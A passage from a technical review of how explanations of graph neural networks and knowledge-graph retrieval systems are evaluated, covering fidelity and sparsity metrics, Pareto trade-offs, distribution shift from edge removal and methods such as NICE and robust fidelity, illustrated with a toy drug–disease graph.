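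They measure faithfulness by correlating these AUC values with the language model's accuracy on outside benchmarks. The text gives the correlation as 0.933 at temperature 0 and 0.070 at temperature 1, but the accompanying table gives 0.976 and 0.846. Neither pair of figures would show that the highlighted facts caused the answers, since a correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation.

### Changes in wording and changes in information

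XGRAG's score measures how much the text of the answer changes, which is different from mutual information. Suppose the language model outputs yes with the same probabilities as in the Drug A example, 0.90 when the prompt includes edge e1 and 0.80 when it doesn't. If a fair coin flip determines whether e1 is included, the mutual information between the flip and the answer is about 0.014 bits. At temperature 0, the model outputs yes in both cases, so the importance of e1 is 0 unless the wording of the answer changes.

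The opposite error is also possible. If deleting a fact changes the response from "Yes" to "Yes, Drug A is an effective treatment", the fact's importance is positive even though the yes-or-no answer is the same. And "Drug A treats Disease B" may be closer in wording to "Drug A does not treat Disease B" than to a plain "Yes".

Scores based on the model's probabilities would avoid these problems. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a retrieved document's score as the probability of a claim with the document minus its probability without it. For e1 this score is 0.10, the same as the deletion score. Unlike GNNExplainer's objective, neither this score nor XGRAG's tests whether the top-scoring facts would be sufficient on their own.

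### Reference labels that resemble the answer

Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on documents from NarrativeQA and FairyTaleQA, which contain questions about stories, and TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions. They used five open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex:

| Method | What it deletes | F1 | MRR | Precision in top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
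| RAG-Ex | words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RAG-Ex | sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG | entities | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| XGRAG | edges | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The headline improvement of 14.81% is the rise in F1 from 0.54 for words to 0.62 for entities. Deleting sentences gave better precision in the top 10% than deleting edges did, although Li and colleagues say that XGRAG does better on every measure at both levels. The F1 scores are hard to compare because words and graph entities are different items, and the share that counts as correct may differ.

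The bigger problem is that Li and colleagues decided which components were correct by comparing texts, without testing what the model used. They labelled a component as important if its similarity to the model's answer was above 0.5. For the answer "They set off to wash clothes", the entity "Clothes" would count as important.

The fact most similar to the answer "Drug A treats Disease B" is probably e4, (Drug C, treats, Disease B). It would therefore get a positive label even if the model had relied entirely on the protein path, and a method that correctly left it out would lose points. A program that skipped the deletions and returned the components most similar to the answer would get a perfect F1.

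One of XGRAG's results suggests that F1 is a poor guide here. Li and colleagues varied the similarity threshold for merging entities in the story of Goldilocks. At a threshold of 0, almost all entities of the same type should merge, so Goldilocks and the three bears could become a single character. Yet F1 was higher at thresholds from 0 to 0.3 (about 0.83) than at 0.65 and above (0.79). They chose 0.7 because it did better on the ranking measures, but those use the same kind of reference. They acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce bias and suggest human annotation as an improvement, though that would measure plausibility.

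### What a single deletion can miss

Some changes in an answer are noise, which Li and colleagues reduce by setting the temperature to 0 and asking for short, consistent answers. Even at temperature 0, a small change to the prompt can alter the wording. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues added one triple to the graph for each of their ten questions and measured the overlap between the explanations before and after, with 1 meaning no change. At temperature 0, nine of the questions had an overlap of 1 and the other had 0.10. The average was 0.91 at both temperatures tested, so removing randomness from the answers did not make the explanations more stable overall.

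A better control is to rewrite the graph without changing its content and measure how often the answer changes. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) does this with causal graphs, which show which variables influence which others. When the graph was the model's only source, rewriting it changed 1.0% of answers, while replacing it with one that implied the opposite conclusion changed 90.1%. This shows that the model was using the graph's content.

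The same experiment shows that a second source can hide this reliance. When the prompt also contained the original problem, the swapped graph changed only 28.1% of answers. Many GraphRAG systems supply text passages alongside the graph, so a fact may get a low score because a passage repeats it. Li and colleagues avoid this by giving the model only the graph, but their scores may not apply to a system that uses both. Even with the graph alone, deleting e1 leaves the similar-drug path intact, so e1 may still get a low score.

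A model can also draw on what it learned in training, which deleting facts from the prompt doesn't remove. In Canedo's experiment, the models scored 0.627 with the correct subgraph and 0.299 with no facts, so they could produce a good part of the answers from training alone. If a model learned in training that Drug A treats Disease B, deleting e1 may not change its answer, whether or not the model had been using e1. This problem could affect XGRAG's tests, because the models' training data almost certainly included the story of Goldilocks.

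Instructions can make a language model rely less on its memory. When Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts, their score without any facts fell from 0.299 to 0.035. XGRAG's prompt also forbids outside information, so deletions from the graph should show more clearly which facts the model relied on. However, the resulting scores describe a model under that instruction, and a model allowed to combine the graph with its own knowledge may rely on different facts.

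### Do answers follow the graph when it changes?

Replacing a fact with a false one is a stronger test than deleting it, because the graph and the model's memory then support different answers. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from 4,028 multiple-choice questions, each with five versions of its graph. One version is intact, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, two contain added distractions, and one replaces the answer with a different entity, so that it might give France's currency as the French franc instead of the euro. One of the four answer options is always that there isn't enough information.

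When the model, a version of Qwen3.5, always received the graph, it gave the expected answer this often:

| Graph | Expected answer | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | the true answer | 60.9% |
| Needed fact removed | not enough information | 54.6% |
| Similar entities added | the true answer | 59.3% |
| Well-connected entities added | the true answer | 59.9% |
| Answer swapped | the swapped answer | 42.4% |

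The fall from 60.9% to 42.4% suggests that the model's memory competes with the graph, although the implausibility of the swapped facts may also contribute. The model clearly uses the graph in many cases, since it would be unlikely to choose the French franc otherwise. The result for removed facts is less certain because about 99% of those graphs contain an entity called "Unknown", which may have revealed that something was missing.

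Pham and colleagues also found that labelling facts by relevance can lower accuracy. They trained a network to identify the facts most relevant to each question and added its guidance to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.0% on intact graphs but fell from 55.4% to 47.4% when a needed fact was missing. The remaining facts were still relevant, and emphasising them seems to have encouraged the model to answer when it should have declined.

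Canedo replaced the whole subgraph with an unrelated one. When the models could also use their own knowledge, their score fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Most of that drop came from losing the correct facts, because the score with no graph was only 0.299. The unrelated graph lowered the score by a further 0.068, though two of the six models showed no such loss. These experiments are good evidence that language models use retrieved facts, but they measure reliance over many questions and do not show whether a particular XGRAG score is right.

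Some systems compute exact importance scores for part of the process. *Ex-GraphRAG* (Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a graph network condenses the retrieved subgraph into a vector for the language model, which also reads the subgraph as text. The paper replaces the usual graph network with one whose output is a sum of separate contributions from each entity, and these contributions are the importance scores. On biomedical questions that need several steps, the system put a correct answer first 29.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best ordinary network.

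When Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 highest-scoring entities, that figure fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of low-scoring entities, such as drug classes and shared protein families, that connect the important ones. That is plausible, but the test removed every entity outside the top 25, not just the connecting ones. The scores are exact only for the vector that the graph network produces. The language model may not use that vector, or may take the answer from the text, so even an exact score for Protein P would not show that Protein P affected the answer.

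## The trade-off between a small subgraph and a faithful one

When Kor Sade and colleagues cut a retrieved subgraph to its 25 highest-scoring entities, their system lost more than a quarter of its correct answers. Any method that shortens an explanation risks a similar loss. Researchers track the trade-off with one measure of size and two measures of how much the prediction changes.

### Sparsity and the two fidelity scores

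Sparsity is the share of the graph that an explanation leaves out:

sparsity = 1 − |*G*ₛ| / |*G*|

The protein path has two of the five Drug A edges, so its sparsity is 0.6. The fidelity scores compare the model's probability for its original answer *ŷ* before and after a cut. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a widely used survey, defines them as

Fidelity+ = *P*(*ŷ* | *G*) − *P*(*ŷ* | *G* without *G*ₛ)

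Fidelity− = *P*(*ŷ* | *G*) − *P*(*ŷ* | *G*ₛ)

averaged over many predictions. Fidelity+ is the loss from removing the subgraph, so a high value means that the subgraph is necessary. Fidelity− is the loss from keeping only the subgraph, so a low value means that it is sufficient.

Papers define Fidelity+ and Fidelity− differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses Fidelity+ for adding the top-scoring parts to an empty input and Fidelity− for removing them, roughly the reverse of the 2020 definitions. Other papers subtract Fidelity− from 1 so that higher is better. All figures below follow the 2020 definitions, which Chang and colleagues also use for knowledge graphs.

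Fidelity− can be negative. On a set of graphs built from tweets, the search method SubgraphX scored −0.11, so the model was on average more confident with only the subgraph than with the full graph. The survey counts lower values as better, but if the aim is to preserve the prediction, a 0.11 rise in confidence is as large an error as a 0.11 fall. Rises and falls can also cancel in the average. Taking the absolute change for each prediction, as Kubo and colleagues do with reciprocal ranks, avoids both problems.

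Some papers count changed labels instead of changes in probability. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) defines Fidelity+ as the share of predictions whose label changes when the subgraph is removed. This is easy to interpret, but a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.51 counts as no change.

Computing either score also means running the model on cut-down graphs unlike those it trained on. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that this distorts the scores.

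### One score for both

The characterisation score, which comes from *GraphFramEx* (2022), combines the two fidelity scores in a weighted harmonic mean:

characterisation = (*w*₊ + *w*₋) / ( *w*₊ / Fidelity+ + *w*₋ / (1 − Fidelity−) )

The weights are usually 0.5 each, which is the default in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a subgraph has to be both necessary and sufficient to score well. For Drug A the scores are:

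| Subgraph | Sparsity | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Characterisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1, e2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| e3, e4 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| e1, e3 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| e1, e2, e3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| e1, e2, e3, e4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The score drops by only 0.05 when the protein path is kept alone and by only 0.10 when it is removed, so the path is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. Keeping only the four path edges leaves the score unchanged, and removing all four lowers it by 0.80.

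Two of the scores look wrong. The pair e1 and e3 beats the protein path by 0.32 to 0.18, although it contains half of each path and supports nothing by itself. This ranking depends on the weights, and the protein path leads by 0.51 to 0.22 if sufficiency gets a weight of 0.9 and necessity 0.1. The other score that looks wrong is the whole graph's, which ties for first place because the score includes no penalty for size.

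The same problem with sufficient explanations appears in real results. The 2020 survey tested several methods on BA-2Motifs, a set of synthetic graphs that each contain one of two planted shapes, with every explanation at a sparsity of 0.7. The last column below applies the characterisation formula to the survey's averages:

| Method | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
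| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

PGExplainer's subgraphs preserve the prediction almost perfectly, better than any other method's, yet their characterisation score is less than half that of random edges. This combined score would badly mislead someone who wanted a sufficient explanation. GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ of 0.50 is less impressive than it looks, because removing random edges does about as much damage to the prediction.

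*GStarX* (2022) uses a combined score that does include size. It multiplies Fidelity+ by the sparsity and Fidelity− by the share of the graph kept, rescales both so higher is better, and takes their harmonic mean. Counting size in edges, this gives 0.56 for e1, e2 and e3, 0.54 for the four path edges, 0.51 for the protein path and 0.50 for the whole graph. So the best Drug A explanation has three edges by this formula and at least four by the characterisation score. The difference comes entirely from how much each formula penalises an extra edge, and no fact about the model determines the right penalty.

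### Explanation as a problem with two objectives

Lonardi and colleagues propose to keep size and effect separate. They define an explanation *X* of a knowledge-graph prediction as a solution to

minimise |*X*| and maximise Ψ(*X*)

where |*X*| is the number of facts and Ψ is a measure of effectiveness, such as the fall in rank after retraining without *X*. One explanation beats another if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and strictly better on one of the two. The explanations that no other explanation beats form the Pareto front.

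Suppose deleting one fact pushes an answer from 1st place to 16th, and deleting two facts pushes it to 31st. The second explanation has twice the effect but is twice as long, so neither is strictly better. A reader who wants the main reason may prefer the first, while someone checking how much support the prediction has may prefer the second.

Lonardi and colleagues allow for several measures of effectiveness at once. With size, Fidelity+ and Fidelity− as separate objectives, two rows of the Drug A table are eliminated. The protein path beats the similar-drug path, which is the same size but worse on both fidelity scores. The four path edges beat the whole graph, which adds only e5. The other four rows, with two, three and four edges, stay on the front. Each is the best choice for some purpose, so no single size is right even for one prediction from a five-edge graph.

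The definition also separates what an explanation is from what a particular program can find. CRIAGE always returns one fact, so it can only look for the most effective explanation of length one. A program that can search more of the graph may find a shorter explanation. Lonardi and colleagues give an example that needs three facts if the program can choose only facts next to the prediction, but two if it can also choose facts one step further away.

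### What four facts buy

To show how such a comparison works, Lonardi and colleagues trained ComplEx, an embedding model whose vectors contain complex numbers, on FB15k-237. They took 50 random test predictions that the model ranked first and explained them with four methods, running Kelpie a second time with a limit of one fact. For each method, they deleted all 50 explanations together and retrained the model once:

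| Method | Facts per explanation | Average places lost | MRR | Still ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 36 of 50 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 40 of 50 |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 39 of 50 |
| AnyBURLExplainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 43 of 50 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 48 of 50 |

Kelpie has the largest effect, about twice that of Data Poisoning, but it deletes almost four times as many facts. Both are therefore on the Pareto front. The other three rows are not, because Data Poisoning has a larger effect while deleting the same number of facts.

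Kelpie is the only one of the four methods whose explanations can vary in length between predictions. But its explanations averaged 3.92 facts, close to its cap of four, which suggests that its search rarely stopped before reaching the cap.

The effects are small in absolute terms. Removing about four facts per prediction still left 72% of the predictions in first place. Either the model had plenty of other support for them, or Kelpie did not find the right facts.

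### Why MRR alone can mislead

AnyBURLExplainer and CRIAGE have almost the same average effect, at 0.16 and 0.14 places. But judging from the other columns, CRIAGE moved only two predictions, one to second place and one to seventh, while AnyBURLExplainer moved seven, six to second place and one to third. Lonardi and colleagues point out that a single prediction accounts for most of CRIAGE's average. Without it, the average would be 0.02.

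MRR is more informative in this case because it clearly separates the two methods. It has the opposite weakness of giving little weight to large falls. A fall from second place to the bottom of an endless list lowers it no more than a fall from first to second. In the earlier toy case with two predictions at rank 2, pushing both to rank 3 gave an MRR of 0.33. A method that pushes one to rank 8 and leaves the other at rank 2 gets nearly the same score, 0.31, even though it fails completely on half of the predictions. Hits@2 shows the difference, because the first method leaves no predictions in the top two and the second leaves one.

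Lonardi and colleagues suggest testing only predictions that start at the same rank *k*, and reporting MRR together with Hits@*k*. They also suggest reporting the average change in rank alongside explanation length, and plotting individual predictions when particular ones matter. This seems sensible and takes almost no extra work, since the experiment already produces these numbers.

Their own results are illustrative and can't support a ranking of the methods. Data Poisoning's lead of 0.02 over one-fact Kelpie is a single place in total across all 50 predictions, and both MRR and the number of first places favour Kelpie. The experiment used one model, one graph and one retraining run per method, with no control run in which nothing was deleted. Kelpie's MRR of 0.821 is close to the 0.84 that Wehner and colleagues measured for DistMult on the same graph with nothing deleted. The noise from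 retraining was probably smaller for ComplEx, since only two predictions moved in the CRIAGE run, but a control run would have shown whether it was.

### Budgets, penalties and preferences

A program has to return a subgraph, so someone has to choose a point on the front. The simplest way is to set a hard budget, a maximum number of edges. With a budget of two or three edges, a search for the subgraph that best preserves the Drug A prediction returns the protein path, possibly with an extra edge that adds nothing. With four, it returns both paths. A budget is easy to explain to a user, but it sets the same limit for predictions that need very different amounts of evidence.

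A penalty weight lets the size vary. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (2026), which explains a GNN that predicts control settings, minimises the gap between the predictions on the subgraph and on the full graph, plus weighted penalties for size. For Drug A, a simple version would be

minimise Fidelity− + *λ* × (number of edges)

If *λ* is below 0.025, the best subgraph is both paths. Between 0.025 and 0.375 it is the protein path, and above 0.375 it is the empty graph. Researchers can't predict these limits without already knowing how the model behaves, so they usually find a weight by trial. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) presents a method that looks for small edits that change a prediction. It reports that a grid search for a weight that gives few edits while still changing the prediction typically settles on a value between 0.1 and 1.

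A penalty also can't reach every point on the front. For example, suppose a program maximises Fidelity+ minus *λ* per edge and may return nothing. Deleting e1 alone gives a Fidelity+ of 0.10, and deleting e1 and e3 gives 0.80. The program returns a pair such as e1 and e3 if *λ* is below 0.4, and nothing if *λ* is higher. It never returns e1 alone, even though e1 is on the front because no other single edge gives a higher Fidelity+. Any weighted sum of fidelity and size has this limitation, because it can only find points where the front bulges outwards. A hard budget of one edge does find e1.

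### Letting the user set the weights

Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, combine a hard budget with weights that the user chooses. The weights cover three properties:

- fidelity, for which they use the characterisation score
- interpretability, which is how well the subgraph matches a library of familiar shapes that the user supplies
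- stability, which is how similar the explanation is to explanations of slightly altered graphs

The method first searches the original graph and several altered copies, looking in each for a connected subgraph that stays within the budget and maximises the weighted sum of fidelity and interpretability. It then searches the original graph again, this time also rewarding subgraphs that resemble the explanations found in the first stage.

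Verma and colleagues compared their method with SubgraphX at budgets of 6, 8, 10 and 12 edges, weighting fidelity ten times as heavily as each of the other two properties. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, their method had higher fidelity at every budget, though at six edges the lead exceeded the noise in only one of two versions. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic set, SubgraphX led at 6 and 8 edges and their method led at 10 and 12. SubgraphX led at every budget on BAMultiShapes, which is also synthetic. Their method led on a set of proteins, but by less than the variation between runs. It was between about 2 and 27 times faster than SubgraphX on the two datasets they timed, and the speedup was largest for small explanations.

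When the weights were varied at a fixed budget of ten edges, fidelity and interpretability competed on MUTAG over only part of the range. Increasing fidelity's share of their combined weight improved fidelity without harming interpretability until that share reached about 27%. Above about 64%, further increases reduced interpretability without improving fidelity. Only settings between those values therefore require trading one for the other. BA-2Motifs had no trade-off because the library contained exactly the two shapes that determine the label, so the most familiar subgraph was also the most faithful.

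Real knowledge graphs are probably more like MUTAG. A pharmacologist could supply familiar patterns, such as a drug that inhibits a disease-linked protein, but a model may have learned to rely on others. In that case, giving weight to familiar patterns makes explanations more plausible but less faithful. Something like this happened on BAMultiShapes, where at every budget the method's explanations matched the library better than SubgraphX's but had lower fidelity. Users can see the weights and set the one for interpretability to zero. On MUTAG, doing so made no measurable difference to fidelity.

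The controls sometimes have little effect. The stability weight barely changed the results on MUTAG, because stability there rose and fell with fidelity. SubgraphX, which doesn't account for interpretability, matched the MUTAG library better than the new method at every budget. None of the tests used a knowledge graph or involved link prediction.

### Curves over several sizes

Testing at only one subgraph size can mislead. On BA-2Motifs, SubgraphX came out ahead at 8 edges but behind at 10. Its fidelity fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 as its budget grew from 6 to 12 edges, possibly because it kept unneeded edges at the margins. In Kubo and colleagues' deletion tests, the leading method also changed as the subgraphs grew.

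*FlowX* (2022) notes that sparser explanations tend to have both a lower Fidelity+ and a higher Fidelity−, so a method can look better just by returning a larger subgraph. Comparisons therefore have to control for size. The 2020 survey recommends comparing methods at equal sparsity and plots both fidelity scores over a range of sparsity levels. For link prediction, Chang and colleagues similarly plot the change in rank against the number of explanatory paths removed.

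Suppose one method ranks the Drug A edges e1, e2, e3, e4, e5, and another ranks them e1, e3, e2, e4, e5. Taking the top edges from each list gives these probabilities:

| Edges taken | First method, kept alone | Second method, kept alone | First method, removed | Second method, removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
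| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two methods look identical at one, three or four edges. At two edges, the first preserves the prediction far better, while the second is far better at breaking it. Only the full curves show that the first method completes one path before starting the next, while the second spreads its choices across both paths.

Curves don't solve every problem. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a later survey with the same main title, objects that the same sparsity affects different inputs differently. A sparsity of 0.6 leaves two edges in a five-edge graph. That is enough for a whole path in the Drug A graph, but it would break the only path in another five-edge graph if that path had three edges. An average over both kinds of prediction would not describe either. Using an edge count instead of a percentage doesn't help, since both graphs have five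 edges.

Reducing the curve to one number can also hide differences between methods. PyTorch Geometric includes a function for the area under a fidelity curve, but two curves that cross can have the same area. *GStarX* reports each method's best combined score over eight sparsity levels, so each method is judged at its most favourable size, though the paper prints the curves as well. A user checking a single prediction can read the curve itself, because it is short. With the first method's ranking, the Drug A prediction comes back once two edges are present but doesn't collapse until three are removed. The pharmacologist can infer from this that there is a second line of evidence and that it runs through e3.

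## How removing edges distorts the test

Every point on a fidelity curve comes from running the model on a graph with edges removed. A model trained only on whole graphs may behave oddly on these reduced graphs, so its confidence can fall because the input is unfamiliar as well as because evidence is missing. Researchers call the difference between the training graphs and the reduced test graphs distribution shift.

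Suppose a network scores each drug by adding up one number per fact. An ordinary fact adds 1, and a fact about the relevant protein adds 5. Every drug in the training data has 20 facts, so the total is 24 with the protein fact and 20 without it. The network learns to answer yes when the total is above 22. A second network averages the numbers instead and learns to tell 1.2 from 1.0.

| Facts left in the graph | Total | Average |
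| --- | --- | --- |
| all 20 | 24 (yes) | 1.20 (yes) |
| the protein fact only | 5 (no) | 5.00 (unclear) |
| all but the protein fact | 19 (no) | 1.00 (no) |
| all but five ordinary facts | 19 (no) | 1.27 (probably yes) |

The protein fact is the only real evidence, but the adding network outputs no when given that fact alone, so the fact looks insufficient. Deleting five irrelevant facts also flips the output, so they look as necessary as the protein fact. The averaging network handles that deletion better, but when given the protein fact alone, it has to produce an output for a value of 5, and its training doesn't determine what that output will be.

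### Missing edges and half-strength edges

In a knowledge graph, the size of the shift depends heavily on the test. Fidelity+ deletes the explanation, and deleting 25 edges from WN18RR leaves nearly the whole graph, so only the area around the query looks unusual. Fidelity− should be much less reliable than Fidelity+ because it keeps only those 25 edges, which removes nearly the whole graph.

Removing edges from small graphs affects both tests. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* trained a network to compress each BA-2Motifs graph into two numbers. On a plot of those numbers, both the planted shapes and the graphs without them lay clearly apart from the whole graphs.

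The search for an explanation creates a different mismatch with training, because a mask passes on messages at partial strength, while every edge in training carried its full message. In the Drug A search, the mask after two steps gave a probability of 0.70, but the four path edges it favoured give 0.90 at full strength. The search was therefore guided by a different probability from the one produced by the subgraph a user would see.

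### Deleting the edge or blocking its message

Even complete removal can mean two things, as the earlier averaging example showed. Deleting an edge makes the network recompute the weights on the remaining messages, while blocking the edge's message leaves those weights unchanged.

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* proves that the two operations give the same output if a network meets two conditions: adding a message of zero never changes the pooled result, and the weight on a message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. GIN, which sums unweighted messages, meets both. GCN scales each message by the number of links at both ends, and GATv2 uses attention weights that sum to 1 at each node, so both fail the condition on weights. Averaging fails the condition on zero messages. The NBFNet that Kubo and colleagues explain pools messages with several statistics, including the average,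 so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Meeting the conditions doesn't make a test sound. The adding network in the drug example meets both, and it still fails on fragments.

An explainer that weakens edges during its own search must also choose between deletion and blocking. The paper therefore presents two versions of Integrated Gradients. One weakens edges before the network computes its weights, which corresponds to deletion, and the other weakens the messages afterwards, which corresponds to blocking. The paper scores the edge rankings from both versions under each kind of removal. The score is the area under a curve showing how far the predicted class's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) falls as the top 10% to 50% of edges are removed.

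The experiments covered nine graph-classification datasets, with 40 trained networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. For GIN, the two removals agreed to within 0.00001, as the theorem predicts. For GCN and GATv2, each version of the explainer did better under its own kind of removal in 9 of the 11 usable combinations. Five of the 11 show the range:

| Dataset and network | Lead of the deletion version when the test deletes edges | Lead of the blocking version when the test blocks messages |
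| --- | --- | --- |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 |

A lead of 1.49 corresponds to an average gap of about three logits over the range tested, which is large. In the last two rows, the blocking version did better on average under both tests.

The experiments compare two versions of one method, so they don't show how a ranking of different explainers would change. The paper says explicitly that its results don't rank explainers. But if the winner can depend on how the tester removes edges, some of the differences in published comparisons may arise because an explainer's search happened to remove edges the same way the test did.

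GNNExplainer is a likely case of this distortion because its mask in PyTorch Geometric blocks messages, so a test that deletes edges measures it on an operation it wasn't optimised for. With the ranking held fixed, the choice of removal method clearly changed its logit score in 7 of the 11 combinations. Testing a version with a deletion-style mask did not settle whether the mismatch distorts the test, because each version won under its own removal method in only four combinations. Restarts on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and a pilot with up to 1,600 steps could not confirm that the runs converged.

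The results also depended on whether damage was measured in logits or probabilities, and on whether both directions of an edge were removed together. For one GNNExplainer ranking on BA-2Motifs, blocking messages did more damage than deleting edges in logits, but less in probabilities. When both directions were removed together, the pattern for Integrated Gradients held in all 11 combinations instead of nine. This matters for knowledge graphs, where removing (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P) but not its inverse edge leaves half of the fact in place.

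The paper offers no corrected fidelity score because it considers neither kind of removal right in general. It recommends that researchers state which removal, output, target class and unit they used, and try both removals unless their question determines which one to use. For a knowledge graph, the question often does. Deletion tests what the model would predict if a fact were missing from the graph, and blocking tests whether information travels along an edge.

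### NICE: noise instead of weaker messages

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines the edges that masks weaken but don't remove during a search. Multiplying a message by 0.3 reduces the information it carries but also makes the message shorter. If an edge carries 20% of a layer's total squared message length, a score of 0.3 lowers that total by about 18%. The network may react to the smaller numbers regardless of the information they hold.

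They call this effect scale drift and show that it occurs even when the mask marks exactly the correct edges. Their theorem on depth adds up the shrinkage from each layer, so the bound would grow with depth even if the shrinkage were the same in every layer. The evidence that the problem gets worse in deeper layers comes from their experiments, in which the gap in message length persisted or widened from layer to layer.

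NICE replaces part of each message with noise of the same length:

new message = √*ρ* · **m** + √(1 − *ρ*) · **ε**

Here **m** is the original message, *ρ* is the edge's score and **ε** is a vector of the same length as **m** in a random direction. Take the message (3, 4), which has length 5. A mask of 0.3 shrinks it to (0.9, 1.2), which has length 1.5. With the same score and the random vector (−4, 3), NICE gives about (−1.7, 4.7), which still has length 5. Other random directions give other lengths, but the average squared length stays at 25.

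This holds for single messages but not for their sum. If 20 neighbours send similar messages, those messages reinforce one another, while 20 random ones largely cancel. A random message may also be a combination of numbers that the network never produces. So noise removes one source of distribution shift and probably adds another.

Luo, Yin and colleagues compared the two methods by leaving intact either the correct edges or a random set of the same size. They measured how much the original prediction deteriorated:

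| Dataset | Masking, correct edges | Masking, random edges | Noise, correct edges | Noise, random edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rings-Count | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

They count the low values for noise, including those for random edges, as a success. But a useful test should do more harm when the wrong edges are left intact than when the right ones are, and noise does almost the same harm in both cases. The network might still be using information in the lengths of the messages, which the noise preserves.

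The full method does better than this table suggests. It learns scores that preserve the prediction under many random draws, with a penalty on their total, and then ranks the edges using integrated gradients. On eight sets of molecules, it had the highest AUC for finding the annotated substructures, such as 0.84 on Rings-Max, where the runner-up had 0.71. This suggests better agreement with chemists' labels, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the noise, because the other methods also had different objectives and ways of scoring edges.

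### Robust fidelity: removing only some of the edges

Robust fidelity leaves the model alone and makes the test graphs less strange. It deletes only a random share of the explanation, or keeps the explanation along with a random share of everything else:

robust Fidelity+ = *P*(*ŷ* | *G*) − average *P*(*ŷ* | *G* without a share *α*₁ of *G*ₛ)

robust Fidelity− = *P*(*ŷ* | *G*) − average *P*(*ŷ* | *G*ₛ plus a share *α*₂ of the other edges)

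Setting *α*₁ to 1 and *α*₂ to 0 gives the ordinary scores. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* uses 0.1 and 0.9 and averages over 50 random draws. It includes two cases in which ordinary fidelity prefers a wrong explanation to the correct one:

| Graph and explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
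| BA-2Motifs, correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.169 | 0.002 |
| BA-2Motifs, wrong | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| MUTAG, correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.092 | 0.303 |
| MUTAG, wrong | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.056 | 0.352 |

High values are better for Fidelity+ and low values for Fidelity−. The wrong explanation gets the better ordinary scores in every comparison, and the correct one gets the better robust scores.

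The main experiment damaged correct explanations by different amounts and checked whether each score ranked the more damaged ones lower. Robust Fidelity+ gave a perfect or nearly perfect order in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network. Ordinary Fidelity+ was erratic and partly or wholly reversed the order in four. In the eighth combination, GIN on the Tree-Grid dataset, both scores ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. The order also depended on the settings, and on the Tree-Cycles dataset it began to reverse once *α*₁ exceeded 0.2.

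"Correct" here means the planted shape or known chemical group, which the network may not have used. The paper treats it as safe to assume that the network did, because the networks are accurate. This assumption is reasonable for the synthetic graphs, where most test accuracies are at least 0.97, but less so for MUTAG, where they are about 0.82.

A small deletion probability *α*₁ keeps the test graphs similar to those the model was trained on, but the score then mostly measures the effect of losing one edge at a time. For Drug A, ordinary Fidelity+ is 0.10 for the protein path (e1 and e2) and 0.80 for the pair e1 and e3, whose removal breaks both paths. If each edge in the explanation is instead deleted with probability 0.1, robust Fidelity+ is 0.019 for the path and 0.022 for the pair. Both edges of the pair disappear in only one draw out of 100 on average, so the score barely reflects that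 the two paths can replace each other.

### F-Fidelity and other models trained for missing edges

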